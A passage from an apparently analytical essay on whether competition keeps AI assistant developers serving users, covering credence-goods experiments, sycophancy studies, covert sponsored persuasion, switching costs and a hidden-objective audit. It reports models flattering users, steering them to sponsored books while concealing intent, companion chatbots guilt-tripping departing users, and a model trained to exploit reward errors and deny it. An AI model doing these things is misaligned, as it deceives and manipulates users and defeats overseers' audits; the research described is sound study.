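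Erlei and Meub attribute the losses to how the agents chose sellers. Once prices had fallen far enough, buyers kept returning to sellers who cheated them, because they considered the price but not what the seller stood to gain from each service. They also clustered on the cheapest seller, who often served about three of the four buyers.

This is weak evidence about real shopping agents. Each condition had only 15 markets, one model played every part, and a sentence or two of instructions is a crude way to give a seller an objective. A user could also instruct her agent to look for conflicts of interest. But the simulation counts against the hope that an agent will catch cheating simply because it knows more and is more patient than its owner. If developers resemble the sellers, what users get will depend mainly on λ, the weight developers put on their own gain.

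### What ChatGPT's users notice

Real users do notice some sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They searched for words related to sycophancy and read the discussions to see how people recognised it.

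The simplest sign was the wording, such as calling an ordinary question "absolutely phenomenal". Other users ran tests. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately gave it weak business ideas, and it endorsed them all. Some put the same question to Claude or Gemini, which gave more critical answers. Others asked a question twice with different framing and saw the answer change to match.

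These tests are good, but they depend on conditions that often don't hold. The startup founder could tell that the ideas were bad because he or she had made them bad. Someone who asks for an honest opinion of a plan usually can't judge it alone. ChatGPT's praise had convinced another user that a project would succeed, and the user lost faith in it only after other people pointed out how eager to please the assistant was.

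Even the users who recognised sycophancy disagreed about its cause. Some thought it was a by-product of training on human ratings. Many believed OpenAI had designed it to keep people engaged and subscribed, and one cited what appeared to be an instruction to GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe". Others blamed users for rewarding flattery. Users who notice the behaviour can leave without knowing its cause, so the cause may not matter for exit. It matters more when they choose another assistant, because a by-product of a common training method is likely to appear in rival companies' assistants too, whereas the result of one company's decision may not.

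The study can't show what share of users notice, because the researchers searched for people who were already discussing the subject, and users who had seen nothing wrong had no reason to post.

### Sponsored answers

Experiments on advertising can measure how often users notice manipulation, because the researchers know which answers they altered. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book from a large catalogue to receive afterwards. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked these books near the top. Others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which either only listed the sponsored books first or also tried to persuade people to choose them.

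| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 41% | 10% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Active persuasion tripled that rate, and only 22% of the people exposed to it reported feeling steered. Most of those who did could say which books the model had been promoting, so the difficulty was in suspecting anything at all. The worked example in the previous section supposed that 20% of users would notice a cut in computation. That guess now looks reasonable, though it may be too high if the developer takes care to hide what it is doing.

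Labels and an upfront warning roughly doubled how accurately people named the promoted books, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Models that concealed their intent sold a third fewer sponsored books than those that didn't. A developer that hides persuasion for fear of detection therefore gives up part of the gain it hoped for, even if hardly anyone detects it.

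The participants may not have lost much. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, from roughly a third. Most people did not mind enough to change a decision worth about a dollar, but they might mind more when the stakes are higher, as with a mortgage. The session was also short, and someone who uses the same assistant daily for a year has more chances to notice a pattern.

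A 2025 experiment also found that users often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that did not disclose them, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers. Yet in a small survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. One participant worried that people who trust an AI model would fail to notice hidden ads, as Salvi and colleagues found.

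Users have a simple defence, at least for now. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up on an earlier finding that most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged by an operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper tested prompts that an ordinary user could add. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect a problem before they add the prompt, and a developer that wanted the revenue could train its model to ignore it.

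### When users caught a switch

The events of September 2025 are better evidence for the defenders of competition. Late that month, people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that some replies, especially in emotional conversations, no longer sounded like it. They compared examples online and concluded that another model was answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that moved individual sensitive messages to a different model. OpenAI had announced such a plan at the start of the month, but affected users had to work out for themselves that it had begun.

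They did so within days, without access to anything inside OpenAI, but they had unusual advantages. GPT-4o had a distinctive, warm manner, and many of its users were deeply attached to it and talked to it daily. When the model changed in the middle of a conversation, they could compare replies from before and after. The substitution also worked in much the same way for everyone, so they could pool their evidence. Users would have none of these advantages if one model gradually changed how it weighs their interests. We also don't know how many people received replies from the other model and never noticed.

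In the terms of the laboratory experiment, users had verified which service they received, but not whether they needed it. OpenAI said the switch was meant to give people in distress a safer reply. A user who noticed the switch could not tell whether her reply was safer, or what else OpenAI might gain by moving people off an older model.

Users may find apparent evidence of an assistant's motives but be unable to verify it, as a later incident shows. Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a purported hidden instruction telling the model to describe the move to newer models as "positive, safe, and beneficial", according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day*. If the screenshot is genuine, OpenAI was using the assistant to shape users' opinion of its own product. The poster said only that it came from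 a credible source, and other users had no way to check.

### Whether experts can look on users' behalf

Few people test their own brakes, but car makers still have reason to fit good ones because mechanics, journalists and safety agencies check them. A market can work without every buyer being an expert if a few experts can find a problem and publicise it. The buyers in the 2011 experiment had no such help, and Dulleck and colleagues leave open whether public information about sellers would have made reputation more effective.

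Independent reviewers already do some of this work for AI assistants. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas during extensive testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A parent could not easily have run such tests. Reviewers can repeat a question hundreds of times, pose as different users and compare several products, so they will catch many misreadings that no individual would.

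They still see only the answers. In the flight experiments, researchers wrote the instruction to favour a sponsor themselves, so the results show that a model will follow such an instruction but not whether any developer has given one. *Just Ask for a Table* also found that reproducing a published rate from the paper alone was harder than it sounds, partly because a model's answers vary between trials. Personalisation is another obstacle because a reviewer's new account doesn't give the assistant a years-old profile to draw on. Salvi and colleagues say such systems are difficult to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

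Developers could publish the objective. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents about how each company wants its models to behave, and under the Model Spec, models should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. An experiment supports the idea that such disclosure helps. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) let human sellers in a credence market hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its objective. When buyers could see that objective, they went to sellers whose model aimed at the greatest total benefit. Those sellers outcompeted both sellers with self-interested models and sellers who made their own decisions. The gains disappeared when the objective was obfuscated.

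This is probably the most encouraging result for competition in the literature on credence goods and AI, because buyers punished self-interest as soon as they could see it. But the experiment guaranteed that the objective shown to buyers was the one in use. Erlei accepts that a seller's own disclosure may need some regulation to be more than "cheap talk". Behaviour specifications also leave out many of the decisions that matter here. A model can follow the Model Spec fully while the company gives it ten seconds to think instead of sixty, because the company makes that choice, not the model. A specification does give reviewers a standard to check answers against, and a company caught breaching it has something to explain.

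An outside audit could check whether the stated objective is the real one, but how well it does so seems to depend on the auditors' access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit a reward model's errors by doing things the reward model supposedly overvalued, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, much as a user does, and it failed.

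One team's failure is weak evidence about what can be found without internal access. This case was also easier than many would be for teams with internal access, because the training data included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. But all four teams were specialists who had been told there was something to find, and a user choosing between Claude and Gemini has neither advantage.

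Weights and training data would not be enough to audit most self-serving claims about what users want. An auditor could not learn from GPT-5.2's weights why OpenAI shortened its thinking time. She would need the results of the company's experiments, the options it rejected, and the metrics it used to judge success. Reddit users who blamed ChatGPT's flattery on engagement targets were guessing at this kind of evidence. Journalists have made some of it public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the New York Times reported that daily and weekly return rates had become the decisive measures of success for ChatGPT, and that managers had overridden an internal team's warning about a sycophantic update.

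## Whether users reward the assistant that serves them or the one that pleases them

Users may not mind an assistant that flatters them, even when they notice it. Someone who shows a chatbot her business plan enjoys hearing that it is brilliant. If a rival assistant tells her that the plan will fail, she may conclude that the rival is the worse product. The argument that user exit disciplines developers holds only if she leaves the assistant that flatters her. If she leaves the critical one instead, competition pushes developers towards misreading what users want.

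We can use the arithmetic behind the deterrence threshold to estimate how strong the incentive to flatter could be. Suppose flattery brings 3% more users to the developer in the earlier example, which earned $8 a month from each. Flattering users would then be profitable even if it cost the developer as much as 23 cents per user per month.

Users might reward flattery because they enjoy having their views confirmed, and would say so if asked. Or they might respond to it in the moment and regret it later, while the developer mistakes that response for what users want. Economists have modelled both possibilities and reached different conclusions about what competition can do.

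### Newspapers that tell readers they are right

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. A newspaper learns some facts, which lie at a point d on a scale, while its readers believe that the truth lies at b. The newspaper can slant its report by an amount s, so that it prints d + s. Readers dislike slant, because they want to be informed, but they also dislike reports that are far from what they believe. Leaving out the price, a reader's loss is

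χ × s² + φ × (d + s − b)²

where χ (chi) measures how much she dislikes slant and φ (phi) how much she dislikes contradiction. The slant that makes this loss as small as possible is

s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

If the facts lie at 0, readers believe 10 and the two dislikes are equally strong, readers are happiest with a report of 5.

Suppose first that all readers share this belief. A newspaper with no rivals prints 5, since that is the report it can charge most for. If a second newspaper entered the market and printed 0, readers would like it less at any given price, so it prints 5 as well. The two newspapers can then compete only on price, so competition makes the news cheaper without reducing its slant.

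The outcome changes when readers disagree. If their beliefs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the two newspapers split the readership. They cater to beliefs of −15 and 15, more extreme than any reader holds, because being further apart lets both charge more. If the facts are at 0, one paper reports −7.5 and the other reports 7.5. A reader who bought both could average the two reports and arrive at the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does by itself.

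That remedy may not carry over to AI assistants. An assistant can slant each answer towards the person asking, whereas a newspaper prints the same edition for everyone. If two assistants both did this, they would lean the same way for any given user, and she would learn little by comparing them. In the drug-company example from Collina and colleagues, the biases cancelled because each company favoured its own product. With assistants, the bias comes from the user, so every provider has a reason to share it.

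By the model's own standard, however, nothing has gone wrong, because readers get the mixture of accuracy and comfort they prefer. A newspaper that printed 0 would be misjudging what they want. The harm lies in what the model leaves out, such as the effect of a reader's mistakes on other people, or the possibility that she would want more accuracy if she thought about it.

The formula also implies that slant will vary by subject. If readers disliked slant nine times as much as contradiction, the newspaper would print 1 instead of 5. A programmer soon finds out whether her code runs, so she has good reason to dislike flattery about it. Someone who asks whether she was right to shout at her sister may badly want a yes, and may never find out if that answer is wrong.

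### Mistaking engagement for enjoyment

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so its λ, in the terms used earlier, is zero. The platform can't observe happiness, so it goes by how long people stay. The paper compares it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

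In the model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v to her on average while her interest lasts, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, her interest continues with probability q. These are the judgments of her considered self. She also has an impulsive self, which acts faster. With probability p, an item draws her into the next one before she has thought about leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". Once her interest has ended, she gains nothing from further items, but she stays until an item fails to tempt her. The averages for a visit are

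value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when she wants to be there and the second covers the time when she is stuck. A rise in q or p lengthens her visit, but only a rise in q makes it better for her. The table shows this for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Platform's content | Items per visit | Value to the user |
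|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer (q = 0.83) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate (p = 0.71) | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the second row from the third. If it can change only moreishness, it will keep raising it, and engagement will climb until any further increase would make the user stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case, the level of moreishness that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

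Moreish content can also be good content. Suppose the value of each item rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.3 as p approaches 1. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where she looks at 6 items and gets a value of 3.5. Up to that point, engagement is a good guide to what she wants. But a platform that maximises engagement will raise p to about 0.86, where she looks at 11 items and again gets no value.

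The paper doesn't include rival platforms, but a rival could limit how high the platform sets p, because the user's considered self decides whether to open the app. If a rival offered her visits worth 1.5, the platform in the table could not raise p above 0.5 without losing her. Competition therefore protects this user better than it protects the newspaper readers, because her considered self makes the choice and doesn't want what the platform is giving her. This protection depends on her knowing what a visit is worth to her, which the model assumes. It also depends on having a rival whose visits are worth something, and a rival that ran the same engagement tests might offer her no more than the first platform.

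How far this applies to an AI assistant depends on how its developer makes money. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee has reason to want subscribers who renew but keep their sessions short, while one that sells advertising or charges by usage gains from every additional turn. ChatGPT's managers reportedly treated daily and weekly return rates as decisive. These rates don't reward long sessions, but a user who returns for reassurance raises them as much as one who returns because the last answer helped.

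### How preference training can amplify sycophancy

Ratings have a similar weakness, and Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on them makes an assistant more sycophantic. They compared answers that endorse a false belief revealed in the user's prompt with answers that correct it. If training pushes only weakly towards high scores, it increases sycophancy when the endorsing answers score higher on average than the correcting ones.

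When training is stronger, the best-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose the original model endorses a false belief half the time. Its corrections all score 1. Nine-tenths of its endorsements score 0, but the remaining tenth are charming enough to score 4. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.4, so light training (β = 0.2 in the earlier formula) lowers the share of endorsements from 50% to 48%. Harder training (β = 1) raises it to 70%. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall in a cautious test, then rise when it trained the model at full strength.

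The same thing can happen without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers to each question, scores them and sends the user the one with the highest score. In this example, four draws cut endorsements to 23%, because a correction usually scores highest. With 20 draws, the answers will probably include one of the charming endorsements, and the share rises to 64%.

The size of the effect also depends on how often the original model endorsed false beliefs. If it did so 1% of the time instead of 50%, the harder training would raise the rate only to about 2%. The danger is therefore fairly small for errors the model reliably corrected before this training, and greatest for those it sometimes corrected and sometimes endorsed.

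Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreement above correction, and that sycophancy shifted as a result in every experimental setup. They also derived a remedy, which subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. A developer that knows about the problem can therefore limit it, but whether it will want to depends partly on whether users would reward it for doing so.

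Raters could also be wrong about what they will value later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a rater judges an answer within a single session, while the results of advice about a marriage or a career take weeks or years to appear. Developers rarely see those results and can't easily trace them to one reply. The user's approval at the end of the turn is plentiful and easy to collect, so developers mostly train on that.

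### An experiment in which people preferred the flatterer

The best-known evidence that users reward sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done. On general questions about personal problems, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers who had answered the same questions. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had decided that they had.

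The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the same forum and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial products do, and others got one that disapproved.

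| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got disapproving ones. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

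People still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated their quality about 9% to 15% higher and trusted their source more. In the live chats, they were also 13% more willing to use the same chatbot again for similar questions. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so they don't seem to have thought they were choosing flattery. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, because the sycophancy that does harm also makes people more likely to return.

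Whether participants preferred the assistant that pleased them to one that served them better depends on what the sycophantic chatbot was compared with. According to an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second chatbot would have condemned even a participant who had done nothing wrong. The researchers had chosen ambiguous conflicts in which nobody knew who was at fault, so it isn't clear that the disapproving chatbot served people better, and a mild preference for the other one is hardly surprising.

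The imagined disputes don't have this problem, because the community had judged the user to be in the wrong and the critical replies followed its reasoning. People preferred the flattering reply there too, but they were judging it on behalf of an imaginary person and didn't have to live with the consequences.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral chatbot. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that an assistant has to disagree quite openly before users notice that it doesn't support their position.

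### An experiment in which people didn't want more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared different chatbots and got a different result. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten of thirty standard economics tasks, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

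The researchers wrote the ordinary chatbot's instructions to imitate products like ChatGPT. For the more sycophantic version, they added a sentence telling it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Half of the conversations with each version used GPT-5.2 and half used the older GPT-4o. Both versions were sycophantic. Sixty-two percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%.

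After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted to use it again in a later task. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. About 65% of people wanted to keep the chatbot they had just used. The extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, which is only weak evidence of a real effect (p < 0.10). Participants knew that the researchers would carry out a small random share of these choices, so they had some reason to answer honestly.

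The ordinary chatbot, which people slightly preferred in these tasks, also appears to have served them better. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final decisions of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together despite its bias towards agreement, apparently because it also mentioned things they had overlooked. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the groups to move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap roughly unchanged. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one seems to have helped less, although it made people more certain of their answers.

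Even if the 1.5-point preference translated directly into cancellations, it would be far below the deterrence threshold of about 11% in the earlier example. The same participants preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by 5 to 6 points, more than three times as much. A developer with a better model could therefore flatter its users somewhat more than its rivals do and still be preferred, while one with a worse model would gain little by flattering them less.

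### Whether assistants are becoming more sycophantic

If users rewarded ever more flattery, we would expect competing developers to supply it. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in the replies. Every model gave more arguments for it than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the trend has been slight and statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that rate, an average model would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as their more sycophantic chatbot.

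They suggest that existing assistants may be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation people like best. This is a reasonable guess, but the flat trend has other possible explanations. Developers may have held sycophancy down after bad publicity, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Sycophancy may also differ by subject. The opening messages were all about economic decisions, so a company could make its assistant much more flattering about people's relationships without affecting this measure.

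### How the two results may fit together

The experiments don't contradict each other, because they compared different pairs of assistants.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic assistant | Disapproves of what the user did | About as sycophantic as current products |
| More sycophantic assistant | About as affirming as current products | More sycophantic than any of 54 other models |
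| Subject | Personal conflicts | Economic decisions |
| Which one people preferred | The more sycophantic | The less sycophantic, by a small margin |

Approval might rise as an assistant becomes more agreeable, peak near the level of current products, and then fall as the flattery becomes tiresome or useless. In that case, Cheng and colleagues would have measured the rise, and Conlon and Schwardmann would have measured the start of the fall.

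The topics may explain as much as the comparisons do. Someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus wants the right answer, which flattery won't give her, so her χ in the newspaper model is high. Someone describing a fight with a friend has more pride at stake and no correct answer to check against. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may be more powerful where people's identity or ego is involved. Their participants were also less eager to consult a chatbot about moral tasks than about others, so even the moral tasks may not resemble the conversations people seek out when they feel wronged.

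Neither experiment tested the choice that matters most for competition, between an ordinary assistant and one that is somewhat more candid but still polite. A rival hoping to profit from other developers' misreading of users would offer the second kind. If users most approve of the current level of sycophancy, the rival will lose users, and competition will keep every developer's assistant sycophantic enough to side with half of the people whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong. If users prefer a lower level, the rival will gain users and the other developers will have to follow. The evidence is thin, but I think competition probably stops sycophancy from growing without limit and does little to reduce it on personal subjects.

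Both experiments also asked for people's opinions within minutes of the conversation, so neither could test whether those opinions changed later. A person who apologised to her friend because of an unwelcome reply from the assistant might be grateful for it a month later, and that might affect which assistant she keeps paying for. If so, it would support the argument from exit.

### Apps that don't let users say goodbye

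AI companion apps, in which people chat with an artificial friend or partner, come closer to Kleinberg and colleagues' moreish platform. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The chatbot responded to roughly two out of five with emotional pressure. It might make the user feel guilty for leaving, hint at a secret she would miss, or write as though physically holding her back.

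The researchers then reproduced these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In the last experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it.

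A company that judged these farewells by engagement would consider them very successful. Users' intention to leave would show up later, if at all, and by then nobody would connect it to a particular sentence at the end of a chat. In Kleinberg and colleagues' table, engagement likewise rises until the user suddenly quits.

The result is mildly encouraging for defenders of competition, because people noticed the manipulation and minded it. But they minded needy and coercive messages, which most increased their stated intention to leave, much more than hints that there was something more to see. If users left in proportion to their resentment, competition would weed out clingy chatbots and leave the ones that are good at arousing curiosity. It is also much easier to say in a survey that you would leave than to abandon a companion after a year of daily conversations.

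### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the developer's side of the market by testing what happens to a model trained to beat its competitors. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, compete at writing sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

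For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience had picked. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they had the trained model compete against the original and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives some of the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the original.

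| Contest and type of falsehood | Model | Gain in win rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
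| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In one post, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. The problem grew in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In the exception, shown in the last row of the table, Llama won more contests and spread less disinformation.

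The relative increases are large, but most of the absolute rates were still low. It is unclear how much of the increase came from training the models to win. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentations in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its win rate hardly changed. Some of the falsehoods may therefore be a side effect of the training, which could have made the models write more vividly and check less. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped separate the two explanations.

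El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and in 520 of 925 cases (56%) the participants said the trained Llama's version would make them more likely to buy. So the gain in persuasiveness was not just an artifact of GPT-4o-mini's judgments.

A simulated audience still can't show what happens after the sale. These shoppers saw only the two messages, so they couldn't know that one of them was false. None of them received the watch case, found that it wasn't silicone and bought from another seller the next time. The human participants didn't buy anything either. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm stays honest because cheated customers don't return, but El and Zou's contests end before any customer could return. The contests show that selecting messages for their appeal at first sight can also select for falsehood. That is a fair description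 of training on ratings, but it leaves out how customers in a market respond after they buy.

### Asking users before they need the answer

If people want different things in the moment and on reflection, a developer could ask them what they want when they have time to reflect. Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider of large language models offer at least one optional mode that it has trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. A user might set her assistant to act as a coach that challenges her instead of a concierge that does what she asks. The assistant would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and she could always overrule it.

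In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this lets the considered self decide. It would also show developers how much criticism people choose before anyone has criticised them, which ratings and session lengths don't show. Conlon and Schwardmann found a hint that such choices might be sensible. Before each task, they asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or a later one. People tended to ask for help with the tasks where they later found it most useful.

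But a coach mode would be harder to sell than a faster model. Its benefits might take months to appear, and a user couldn't easily tell whether it had helped her or whether she would have managed anyway. She could turn it off the first time it gave an unwelcome answer, and a developer that watched only what she did next would record that she preferred the concierge.

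## What it costs a user to leave

A user who finds a better assistant may still have to learn a new product, recreate the instructions she gave the old one and explain herself from scratch. Economists call these burdens switching costs, and they disagree about whether they make markets less competitive.

Paul Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, studied a market in which firms compete for uncommitted customers in the first period, and each customer would lose something by changing supplier in the second. Suppose two developers sell identical assistants that cost $60 per user per year to run, and a user values the time and trouble of switching at $30. In the second year, a rival can't charge less than $60 without losing money, so the user's current developer can charge her up to $90 and keep her. Both developers foresee that $30 profit in the first year and compete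 for it, which pushes the opening price down to $30. Ignoring interest, she pays $120 over the two years, the same as if switching took no effort.

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, call this pattern a bargain followed by a rip-off. Current prices for AI assistants may be the bargain. In CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, PNC Bank economist Brian LeBlanc says now is when "it's cheapest to use these services" and wonders whether developers will raise prices later. But prices may be low for other reasons, such as investors willing to pay for growth.

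The user in the example comes out even because the developer exploits her through the price, but she does worse if it exploits her through the service. Suppose the second-year fee is fixed at $60 and the developer interprets her preferences in a self-serving way that saves it $10 a year but makes the assistant worth $25 less to her. She stays because moving would cost her $30. Competition in the first year lowers the opening price by the $10 the developer expects to save, but she still loses $15 overall, which nobody gains. She would pay $10 more for a promise not to do this, but she would need a way to check that the developer kept it.

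In practice, a developer has old and new users at the same time. If it must treat them all alike, it can't exploit the old ones without becoming less attractive to new ones. An assistant with memory weakens that restraint, because the developer could treat a user of three years differently from one who signed up yesterday. Collina and colleagues found that users do better when providers can tailor a policy to each of them, but in their model users lose nothing by switching.

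### When switching costs lower prices

Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi (2009) challenged the view that switching costs raise prices in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* They used households' purchases of orange juice and margarine to estimate how much people favour the brand they bought last time, then simulated competition between the brands. In the simulations, prices were up to 18% lower with switching costs than without them, and did not rise even when switching costs were about as large as the product's price.

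Shoppers are only loosely tied to a brand, and some switch every week. A firm therefore has to keep winning customers, and each one it wins is worth more because she will probably buy again. In the simulations, the gain from attracting customers outweighed the gain from overcharging those who would have stayed anyway. In Klemperer's second period, by contrast, no new customers arrive, so the firm has no reason to hold down its prices.

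The finding that moderate switching costs can lower prices helps users whose preferences are misread only if new customers can see the misreadings. Shoppers can see the price of orange juice on the shelf, but subscribers need months to appreciate a more honest reading of their preferences. A developer competing for new subscribers therefore gains little from improving that reading, and will readily offer a free month or a more capable model instead. Moderate switching costs could make assistants cheaper without making them more faithful to what users want.

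### Paying for what one no longer wants

People also stay with services through inertia, meaning that they would leave if they considered the choice afresh but never get round to it, even when leaving would take two minutes. A user who keeps an assistant because it knows her work well may have weighed the alternatives and chosen sensibly. But if she has forgotten that she pays for it, she hasn't chosen to keep it, and a rival's better offer won't lead her to switch.

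*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment card replacements to measure how much the need to cancel keeps people subscribed. A subscription normally renews until the customer cancels. But when a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the customer usually has to give the seller the new details, so that month she must act to keep the subscription. If many people let it lapse then, some of them had probably been paying for something they no longer valued.

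The researchers studied ten large American subscription services, covering entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers, using card records from August 2017 to December 2021. They compared people whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. Retention, the share of customers still subscribed after a given period, fell sharply in the replacement month for all ten services, though by very different amounts.

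This drop has two possible explanations, and the records can't separate them. People may have been inattentive until the lapsed payment reminded them. Or they may have known they wanted to leave but found cancelling too much trouble, until the payment lapsed and they could leave by doing nothing. In that case, some people also lose a subscription they would have kept, because updating a card is a nuisance too. Einav and colleagues therefore estimated a separate model for each explanation.

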